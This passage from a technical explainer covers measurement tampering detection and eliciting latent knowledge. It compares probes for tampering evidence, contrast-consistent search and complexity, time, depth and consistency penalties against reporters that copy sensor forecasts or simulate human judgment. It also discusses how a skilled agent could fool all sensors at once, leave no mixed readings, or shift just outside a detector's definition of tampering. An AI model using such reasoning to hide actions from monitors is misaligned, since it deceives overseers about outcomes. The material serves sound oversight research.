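The two techniques also worked reasonably well on a version of the stories in which the trusted examples didn't have to use simple English. On another version, they separated real from fake positives as well as the researchers could measure, but that version was easy. Its trusted stories were those that contained none of 14 words such as "hack", "trick" and "fake", and the honest plans in its untrusted set rarely sounded like tampering.

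### When sensors disagree innocently

Probing for evidence of tampering treats every disagreement between sensors as a sign of tampering. This is reasonable for the vault and the stories, where innocent actions rarely or never produce mixed readings, but it is a poor assumption for the other two datasets.

In the text properties data, the sensors could give mixed readings by chance if the original passage already contained something they detect, such as a prediction, or if the editing model failed to add the film reference.

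In the function correctness data, mixed readings usually mean an ordinary bug. For instance, a function that mishandles empty lists passes every test that doesn't use one. About 46,000 untrusted functions pass some tests and fail others, compared with about 11,000 trusted functions. A probe trained on these mixed examples may not detect fake positives, even though fake positives also contain bugs. Those bugs don't affect any test, so the predictor may never represent them.

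The predictors for these datasets were also weak, which may explain the poor results better than innocent disagreement does. Roger and colleagues consider the weak predictors the main reason every method scored low on function correctness. They don't know whether the failures come from real problems with the techniques or only from unrealistic datasets. Adding innocent disagreements to the vault data, where the predictor is accurate, would help separate the effect of disagreement from that of a weak predictor.

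On the stories, two attempts to make the labels cleaner did not significantly affect the results. The researchers tried not counting it as tampering when an AI failed the check of its financial records but passed the other two, because an honest AI might do the same. They also added cases in which all the readings were bad but the auditor saw clear evidence of interference.

### Attacks that leave no trace

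A skilled agent may rarely fail. Suppose an agent steals the diamond and attacks three sensors, and each attack works independently with the same probability:

| Chance of fooling each sensor | All three fooled | Mixed readings | Mixed examples per 100 complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 600 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27% | 37 |
| 99% | 97% | 3% | 3 |

Even if the agent fakes each of the three readings successfully 99% of the time, 10,000 thefts would produce about 300 mixed examples, which might be enough to train a probe. This estimate assumes that the fakes fail independently, and that assumption matters more than the success rate. If the agent takes over the computer that stores all three readings, the attack succeeds or fails as a whole and may produce no mixed readings, however skilled the agent is. Roger and colleagues are more confident about detecting tampering that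 consists of separate parts, and they accept that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail.

Training makes examples of partial tampering scarcer because it rewards agents for avoiding mixed readings. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* suggests two ways to produce more. People could fool some of the sensors, which is easier than fooling all of them. Developers could also train a copy of the agent with a smaller penalty for inconsistent readings and let it tamper in a safer setting. The copy's attempts would probably resemble the agent's more closely than people's would. Neither approach helps with an attack that can't partly fail.

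Daniels and colleagues argue that another option is to use a method that doesn't need disagreement, such as their own, which treats the untrusted examples as unlabelled and ignores their readings. On the vault data, its AUROC was within 0.01 of that of probing for evidence of tampering, but it did less well on the stories.

### Outsiders and missing sensors

Someone other than the agent may tamper with the sensors. Suppose hackers attack the cameras, and the agent stops them and keeps the diamond safe. Evidence of tampering was a plausible outcome, as it is when the agent itself attacks the cameras. Roger and colleagues concede that their approach can't tell the two situations apart, so it could penalise an agent for defending the sensors. They say outside tampering doesn't arise in most of the scenarios they consider, though they did include some in the stories, where hackers try to convince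 the auditor that a successful AI has missed its target.

A more basic objection is that people can't build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. A reviewer made this objection to *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, which argues that detecting tampering would be enough to oversee AI on many tasks. In the post's example, an AI running a power plant might pretend to generate electricity by buying it elsewhere or hacking the meters, and independent measurements could expose both tricks.

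The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the post's claim covers only outcomes that people could measure reliably if nobody tampered with the measurements. The post restricts the approach to concrete results that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and notes that some outcomes would be hard or expensive to measure. It gives AI safety research as a counterexample, since people might recognise a finished solution but be unable to judge the intermediate steps. The two sides still disagree about how many important tasks fall outside these limits, which nobody has counted.

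The benchmark gives the reviewer some support. In function correctness, its most realistic dataset, the sensors are unreliable even without tampering, because a wrong function can pass every test by accident. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* also acknowledges that it has no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the structure its techniques need. Developers could therefore apply these techniques to a new problem without knowing whether disagreement between the sensors is evidence of tampering.

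### Training an agent against the detector

None of these experiments trained an agent to avoid detection. A commenter on the weak-to-strong post argues that penalising known tampering would only shift the agent towards behaviour that falls just outside the definition of tampering but has most of the same benefits. The agent would also have an incentive not to develop the clear internal distinction between tampering and honest work that a probe needs.

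The reply describes a more limited use of the detector, in which people would rate a detailed report of everything the agent did and its effects, and the detector would lower the reward only if the agent interfered with the report or the raters. The hope is that such interference looks so different inside the model that a fixed detector would keep working throughout training. The commenter accepts that this might work where people can oversee the agent well, but expects developers to want AI for tasks that people can't oversee well.

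A probe for evidence of tampering gets its training examples from clumsy attempts, but a penalty on detected tampering removes those attempts first. Keeping old examples would preserve what the probe has learned about familiar tricks, but an agent that found a new trick and never failed at it would supply no new examples.

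## Do consistency and contrast methods single out the true state?

Unlike probing for evidence of tampering, contrast-consistent search needs no failed tampering attempts, and it needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching a language model's activations for a feature that obeys this rule. They expected few other features to obey it, so the search might find the model's internal representation of the truth even when its output is false.

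### How the search works

The method turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, the same text completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". For the vault, one text in the pair could be a description of a plan followed by "Is the diamond in the vault? Yes". The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each, φ⁺ for "Yes" and φ⁻ for "No".

These activations differ in two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each of them, and do the same for "No":

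φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

A linear probe turns the results into p⁺ and p⁻, its probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two towards 0. The confidence loss alone would be zero even if both probabilities were 0. After training, the probe's answer is the average ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and a value above 0.5 counts as "yes".

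However, the losses can't distinguish a consistent probe that gives the probability that a text is true from one that gives the probability that it is false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe how statements joined by "and" could be used to tell the two apart without labels. For the vault, a single trusted example would be enough to do this. But that example can't show whether the search has found the state or the sensor forecast, because the state and the forecast agree on it.

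Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. They averaged the results over five models, because the sixth had already been trained on most of the data. The probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for a bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels.

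One test of the probe resembles a situation where a sensor is fooled. The prompt began with questions paired with wrong answers, to mislead the model into giving more wrong answers. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe was not just copying the model's output. But most of the other models resisted the misleading prompt. UnifiedQA also had not been trained to give those wrong answers, whereas a sensor predictor is rewarded in training for predicting a fooled sensor's false readings.

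### The losses on a fake positive

Suppose a plan feeds the camera a recording and lets a thief take the diamond, and the predictor represents both that the diamond will be gone and that every sensor will show it still there. The table shows the losses of several probes on the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Probe | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
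|---|---|---|---|---|
| State probe | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Sensor probe | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepts every text | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The method rules out the last two probes but does not distinguish between the first two, because "the sensors will show a diamond" is as consistent under negation as "there is a diamond".

The sensor probe can even have a lower loss than the state probe. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to what the sensors will report, but a 30% chance to the diamond still being there. If each probe outputs the predictor's own probabilities, the state probe gives 0.3 for the diamond being there and 0.7 for it being gone. Its confidence loss is then 0.09, more than 200 times the sensor probe's. Training could reduce this loss by enlarging the state probe's weights, but that would make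 the probe overconfident.

Unreliable sensors have the opposite effect. If the predictor assigns a 99% probability to the diamond being there but only 90% to a good reading, the state probe's loss is 0.0001 and the sensor probe's is 0.01. In both cases, the probe with the lower loss is the one that tracks whatever the predictor is more confident about. That may often be the readings, since the predictor is trained to forecast them accurately.

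### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same problem arises for any yes/no feature whatever.

Their first theorem concerns perfect probes. Let h be any feature of a question that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then some probe has a loss of zero and answers every question with h. The proof is to take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h and put it into the formulas:

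- The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the confidence loss is 0.
- The answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

So h could be whether the diamond is there, whether every sensor will report that it is there, or whether the plan's description has an even number of letters.

A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. It first corrects an asymmetry in the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with

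min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

The theorem states that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe already gives the desired answer, leave it alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The proof again has three steps:

- The consistency loss becomes [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]². The expression in brackets is the old one with its sign reversed, so its square is the same.
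- The confidence loss takes the minimum of the same four numbers in a different order.
- The answer changes from ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] to 1 minus that value, so "yes" becomes "no" and "no" becomes "yes", unless the value was exactly 0.5.

For example, a probe that outputs 0.1 and 0.7 has a consistency loss of 0.04 and a corrected confidence loss of 0.01. Reversing its outputs gives 0.9 and 0.3, which have the same two losses but the opposite answer. In the vault data, a state probe would become a sensor probe with an identical loss if its outputs were reversed on the 2,000 fake positives among the untrusted programs and on the few programs where a sensor misses a safe diamond.

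The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if the method does find knowledge, the explanation must lie in the model, the prompt or the training algorithm, because the losses give no reason to expect it.

Stricter logical tests would not help much to distinguish the true state from predicted sensor readings. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses contrast-consistent search on 16 models and checks whether agreeing with a statement gets a similar score to disagreeing with its opposite. A sensor forecast could also pass that test, since answering yes to "the sensors will show a diamond" means the same as answering no to "the sensors will not show a diamond". Good forecasts of the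 readings come from a coherent probability distribution, so they can satisfy every law of probability.

### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the search finds in practice. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of which (T5-FLAN-XXL) had extra training to follow instructions. They trained 50 probes for each setting, starting from different random weights. They also applied two standard methods that need no labels to the differences between the two halves of each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into clusters.

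The first experiment used prompts that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all the methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when they were added. PCA and k-means had learned to tell the two words apart, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so with 100% accuracy. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less.

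In the second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's real sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well, so information about their real sentiment was still available to the unsupervised methods.

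Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same results without representing what Alice thinks, by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

A third experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers. The result may not generalize, since *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) could not reproduce it on three other models.

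Finally, Farquhar and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions and changed only the wording of the prompt, with no added distraction. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate. But choosing the best wording requires labels, which nobody would have in the cases the methods are meant for.

### Why the search finds prominent features

Contrast pairs seem to matter much more than the special losses. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's calculation from the original results that PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair is about 97 to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. In their own experiments, the two methods also agreed more often than expected from their separate accuracies.

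Laurito and colleagues give a derivation that helps explain this. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. Normalisation makes the averages of X and Y zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if both halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance if the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. If one half is always at 1 and the other at −1, the variance is 4. If both are always at the same place, it is 0. PCA picks the direction with the largest variance, so it already looks for confident and consistent features, and it prefers the most prominent one.

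Suppose the difference between a pair's halves has two coordinates, 1 or −1 for the true state and 3 or −3 for the sensor forecast. Each is positive half the time, and their signs disagree on one example in ten. The main direction of variation has weights of about 0.27 on the state and 0.96 on the forecast. A real positive, where both coordinates are positive, scores about 3.2 and passes. A fake positive, where only the forecast is positive, scores about 2.6, so it passes too. If the two coordinates' sizes were swapped, the fake would score about −2.6 and fail. The result therefore depends on which coordinate is more salient, as it did for a probe trained on trusted labels. The forecast's weight is 3.6 times the state's here, compared with 3 times for gradient descent on the trusted set, so adding unlabelled examples has made the bias toward the forecast slightly worse.

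But a plain forecast of the readings can't produce these coordinates. Both halves of a pair describe the same plan, so the forecast is the same in both and disappears when one half is subtracted from the other. "Banana" also cancels, because it appears in both halves. Laurito and colleagues explain that the word can still mislead a probe if the model also represents combinations of features. For instance, one direction might show whether a prompt contains exactly one of "positive" and "Banana", and that feature changes between the halves.

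A sensor predictor would likewise need a feature for whether the final "Yes" or "No" matches its forecast of the readings, or one for whether it matches the true state. A predictor that has only turned plans into readings may have neither feature, because its training never required it to compare a plan with an answer. Developers could teach it to make this comparison by training it on texts that end with a correct report of the readings, but then the sensor forecast would be the easiest thing to compare an answer with.

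None of the experiments on contrast methods used a model trained to forecast sensor readings, so applying their results to such a model is an inference. The theorems do apply, because they hold for any model. Nobody has tested whether the sensor forecast would be the most prominent feature in a contrast pair.

### Listing the candidates

Collin Burns, the 2022 paper's lead author, had argued that the search only needed to produce a short list. Burns expected a capable language model to represent only a few truth-like features, such as what is true and what a person would say. Researchers could find one feature, then keep looking for others uncorrelated with those already found. A little extra information would then pick out the right one. For example, on questions too hard for any person, the feature for what a person would say should be close to 50%, while the model's own belief might be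 confident. Burns thought that even a list of about a thousand candidates would be manageable.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those beliefs is consistent under negation. They also expect powerful models to simulate other agents, whose simulated knowledge would have the same logical structure as the model's own.

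The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues offer some support for Burns, because some probes trained without labels found the right answer where the models had been trained to give a wrong one. But those models had also learned the right answer during fine-tuning.

The opinions of political groups are less useful for predicting sensor readings, so a sensor predictor's list might really be short. But the list would include the sensor forecast, and the search might well find that first, because the forecast was the training target. Burns's test with hard questions wouldn't rule it out, because when a plan feeds the camera a flawless recording, the predictor can be very confident about the readings even if people would struggle to work out what happened.

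Looking for a second, uncorrelated feature would not return the state itself, because the state and the readings are correlated. In the example where they disagree one time in ten, their correlation is 0.8. If both are written as 1 or −1, the part of the state that is uncorrelated with the forecast is the state minus 0.8 times the forecast:

| Example | State | Forecast | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|
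| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fake positive | −1 | 1 | −1.8 |
| Diamond gone, bad reading | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Diamond safe, bad reading | 1 | −1 | 1.8 |

This would separate real from fake positives very well, but it is much worse at separating ordinary successes from ordinary failures, where a little noise could reverse the answer. Anyone who judged the candidates by their accuracy on trusted examples might therefore reject the most useful one.

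Developers know the readings on the untrusted set, so they can recognise a candidate that depends only on those readings. Burns's argument leaves out this advantage, which matters because there are many such candidates. Three yes/no sensors have eight possible combinations of readings, and assigning "yes" or "no" to each gives 256 possible rules. The trusted set fixes the answers for only two combinations, all good and all bad, so 64 rules fit it perfectly. One is to follow the majority, and another is to use only the second sensor. All 64 give "yes" for every fake positive, since its readings are all good.

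Developers could discard all 64 by requiring a candidate to give different answers to some examples with the same readings. That would leave the state probe, but also a probe for what a person would conclude from the video and one for whether a program overwrites a function, since all three also obey negation.

### Normalising in clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two halves of each contrast pair and clustered the averages. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so the averages shouldn't show which half is true. Within each cluster, they then normalised the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, instead of doing so over the whole dataset.

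In the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, suppose one direction has the value 1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" and −1 when it appears with "Shed". Over the whole dataset, the texts ending in "positive" average 0 in this direction, so ordinary normalisation does not remove the distraction. If the prompts with "Banana" form their own cluster, every "positive" text in it has the value 1, and subtracting their average leaves 0. Whether the text is true still varies within the cluster, so that information remains.

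This worked well against random words. On the language model Mistral-7B, it raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.51 to 0.81 for PCA. A probe trained on correct labels reached 0.94. However, Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on maths problems where the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, and found no appreciable improvement.

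The same idea suggests a simple way to remove a sensor forecast, though it is untested. Since developers know the readings, they could train a contrast probe only on untrusted examples whose readings are all good. If the predictor confidently forecasts good readings for all of them, "Yes" always fits the forecast, and normalisation removes the forecast completely. What remains of the state depends on how common fakes are. Let q be the share of examples for which "Yes" is the true answer, and give true texts the value 1 and false ones −1. The "Yes" texts then have an average of 2q − 1, and their variance around it is 4q(1 − q):

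| Real positives | Real positive after normalisation | Fake positive after normalisation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 80%, as in the vault data | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |

With the vault's mix, a clear signal about the state would remain. If only 1% were fakes, almost any other feature could be more prominent. Like concept erasure, this works only if the untrusted set contains enough tampering. It also removes only the part of the forecast that is the same for every example, so the probe could still find differences in the predictor's confidence.

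An algorithm that chooses its own clusters may also separate the real positives from the fakes, in which case normalisation will remove the state as well. This can happen because a fact about the vault, such as the diamond's absence, can appear in both halves of a pair, and so in their average.

### Three challenges and two hopes

In 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on data designed to be less convenient than the usual benchmarks. They looked at methods that use no labels, and at "easy-to-hard" methods, which train on labelled easy examples and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. A probe trained on a trusted set is a case of the second kind. They set three challenges:

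| Challenge | Data | Llama 3.1 model | Closest counterpart in the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features more salient than truth | Maths solutions, political statements, comments on news sites | 8B | A prominent sensor forecast |
| Unbalanced training data | Maths solutions, sequences of computer commands | 8B, and also 70B for the commands | Rare fake positives |
| Questions without a clear answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | 70B | A diamond behind permanently frozen sensors |

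Some methods read the answer from the model's output. The simplest was to ask the question directly. Another was to have the model label some examples, put those labels into the prompt, and repeat the process several times. The other methods were linear probes, namely contrast-consistent search, PCA, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on number comparisons. Random probes and probes trained on correct labels served as comparisons.

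They hoped to do better by combining both kinds of method, for instance by training a probe simultaneously on the contrast-consistent losses for hard questions and on labels for easy ones. They also hoped to do better by combining many probes into an ensemble, in case one of them tracked the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or taken from successive PCA directions.

One version of the ensemble added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples. The other gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. For the vault, a state probe and a sensor probe both score perfectly on the trusted set, so this second version would give them equal weight.

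The earlier results on salience, for maths problems and political statements, come from the first challenge. The exceptions on the political statements were the PCA ensembles, whose answers were closer to the accuracy labels than to the political ones. On the news comments, the task was to identify sexually explicit comments. Every method except the one with repeated self-labelling, including the PCA ensembles, gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

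The second challenge is that normalisation assumes a balance of true and false claims. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out that all the original experiments used balanced data and showed that imbalance can impair the method, as the formula 4q(1 − q) would suggest. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" text is true, so subtracting the average of these texts removes the information about truth along with the information about the word "Yes".

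The results only partly fit this explanation. When all the maths solutions in the training data were correct, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did about as well as on balanced data or better, although normalisation should have removed the truth signal there too. The formula therefore leaves out something about how these models represent correct and incorrect claims.

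The computer commands are closer to tampering. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and in the malicious ones an AI agent downloaded and ran a harmful file while supposedly doing another task. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model. It wasn't trained on the commands, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, although contrast-consistent search got 0.75 there with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as the length of the text.

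For the third challenge, a good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. The researchers mixed the two kinds of question equally and measured how much of the variance in the scores came from differences among the maths solutions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

This is 0.5 if the scores for both kinds have the same distribution, and close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average maths score. Every method that didn't use the correct labels stayed below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. The method with repeated self-labelling classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some of the purely unsupervised methods had only learned to tell maths from politics.

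A similar failure could occur in the vault. If every sensor is permanently frozen, the predictor may have no estimate of whether the diamond is there, so a state probe should output about 0.5. The confidence loss penalises that output, whereas a probe that tracks the sensor forecast can still give confident outputs.

The first challenge is the closest match for a salient sensor forecast, but Canavan and colleagues used distracting features that had little or no correlation with the truth, so a method that followed them lost accuracy on the test labels. A sensor forecast, by contrast, is usually right. A perfect sensor probe would be correct on about 90% of the untrusted vault programs, far more than the 71.2% that contrast-consistent search averaged in its original tests, yet it would miss every theft that fooled the sensors.

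## Can training penalties rule out a probe that reports the sensors?

If a state probe and a sensor probe fit the labels equally well, developers could make training charge for something besides wrong answers. They would minimise

total loss = loss on the labels + λ × penalty

where λ sets the penalty's strength. With error-free labels, both probes have the same loss, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total, however weak the penalty is. Mistakes in the labels make this harder. In the earlier example with ten mislabelled videos, the human simulator's loss was 46 lower than the direct translator's, and the penalty would have to make up that difference.

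Christiano and colleagues analyse five penalties, all of which target a human simulator. Some work differently against a sensor probe, which only has to copy a forecast.

### Complexity

The simplest penalty is the sum of the reporter's squared weights. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator only has to record how the predictor represents each human concept. The translator has to record even less if it answers only one question, such as where the diamond is.

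This penalty fails if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones. If the predictor reasons about fundamental physical fields, a translator would have to build up from fields to atoms, molecules and bodies to count the people in a room. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example of this in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the counts with objects that sit still, flicker or move. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator stores how the objects behave, which takes space that grows more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that an object of n cells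 takes n bits in the translator and 2,000 + 10√n bits in the simulator. The translator is then simpler for objects of fewer than 2,500 cells, and the simulator for larger ones.

A sensor probe is very simple, because it copies a yes/no forecast that the predictor already outputs. A complexity penalty therefore tends to favour it over a probe that reports the true world state.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows that adjusting λ doesn't help. The trusted examples were at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is the state and the second is the sensor forecast, so the slope of the label loss is always a multiple of (1, 3). The slope of the squared-weight penalty is a multiple of the weights. Training stops where the two slopes cancel, so the final weights must also be a multiple of (1, 3). Changing λ changes the size of the weights but not their direction, so a fake positive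 always gets 80% of a real positive's score. Penalising the sum of absolute weights would again leave weight only on the forecast.

### Computation time

A penalty on computation time might favour a translator over a human simulator, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. The translator's advantage might grow as predictors do more of the inference.

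The counterexample is a predictor with perhaps 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question means checking a large share of them. Even a trivial operation on each variable would then take a lot of computation. If the training questions need only easy human reasoning, the simulator answers them faster than a probe that checks the variables.

Harder questions could reverse this, but only if the translator can answer them. Asking about an encrypted message is no use, because the predictor may not be able to decrypt it either. Developers would need questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick for the translator, which can look up what happened. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and they were much more hopeful about this counterexample than about the earlier ones.

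A time penalty doesn't distinguish a linear probe that reports the true state from one that reports the sensors on the same layer, because each computes one weighted sum. If extracting the state takes further steps, the penalty favours the sensor probe.

### Dependence on the predicted images

The predictor generates its predicted images last, after computing what will happen in the vault. A reporter that depends on those images is suspect, since the diamond's location should be available earlier. The third penalty increases with the amount of computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's computation.

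Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips, because that affects what people will believe.

But what people will believe can be settled before what happens to the diamond. A robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody could notice, then steal the diamond only if the theft will stay hidden. Once the robber controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it may or may not be stolen. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty can favour a reporter that uses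 it.

Penalising depth looks more useful against a sensor probe than the first two penalties, because the forecast of the readings is the predictor's final output. If a predictor with 24 layers computes what happens to the diamond by layer 12 and the readings by layer 20, the penalty would favour the state probe. The predictor might detect a frozen camera at layer 6 and forecast good readings immediately, but the trusted set contains no frozen cameras, so this wouldn't help a probe fit the labels. A more serious problem would arise if the predictor could forecast the readings for ordinary plans without computing what happens to the diamond at all.

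Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer in their quirky models also favours early layers. With this rule, their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. This supports looking at earlier layers, though they trained a probe on every layer and then chose one, so the training didn't penalise depth.

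### Working with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor that used those variables differently. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The fourth penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which the reporter's answers look plausible to a person.

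Nobody could count these predictors directly, so the proposed algorithm searches for an alternative predictor that is simple and fits the reporter's answers. The penalty is higher if the alternative does much better than the real predictor on those two measures.

A reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what the real predictor looks like. Before each answer, it quickly checks whether the predictor matches, then simulates a person if it does and answers nonsensically if it doesn't, so it works with only one predictor. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a short description, as it would if it applied the same few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms. Such a predictor could still be very hard to translate.

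A linear sensor probe is too simple to use this trick, but it may not need it. Reordering the predictor's internal activations and adjusting the later weights to match leaves every forecast unchanged but breaks both sensor probes and state probes. The penalty distinguishes the two only if the sensor probe reads the forecast directly from the predictor's output.

### Inconsistent answers

The last penalty compares answers across many inputs. If two plans are nearly identical and a reporter reports tampering only in the one where people could see it, the reporter is probably simulating people.

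Statistics could reveal subtler inconsistencies. Suppose there is usually a 1% chance that a vault stops a robber and a 1% chance that tampering hides the theft. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor models this effect, but people notice the accesses and don't understand them. About half of these plans end with a diamond on camera.

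People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator divides these cases between the two explanations. Across all the plans with the memory accesses, the answers are roughly as follows:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

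The simulator's two answers almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault makes them exclude each other. People could penalise that pattern.

A reporter could respond by adjusting its answers until the pattern disappears. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find where human expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might reveal those errors, so the reporter may not need to run the huge predictor many times. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, running the double-sized model repeatedly still takes relatively little compute. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

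### Copying a forecast or simulating a person

Which reporter a complexity penalty favours depends partly on the training data. Suppose copying the forecast costs 1 unit, detecting each familiar trick costs 1 more, extracting the true state costs 30, and simulating a person's reasoning costs 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the balance can change:

| Tricks with correct labels in the training data | Forecast plus trick detectors | True state | Simulated person |
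|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the trusted set | **1** | 30 | 1,000 |
| 10 | **11** | 30 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 41 | **30** | 1,000 |

Labelled examples of obvious tampering and a complexity penalty could therefore work together, even if neither would be enough alone. Each new kind of trick adds complexity to the patched sensor probe but not to a probe that reports the true state. But the examples must cover many different tricks, because a single detector could handle a thousand variations of the same trick.

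Simulating a person may also add much less than 1,000 to the penalty. A predictor that forecasts events involving people already needs a good model of human behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with such a predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. The penalty would then apply only to the connection between the reporter and the model.

### Proposals from the 2022 contest

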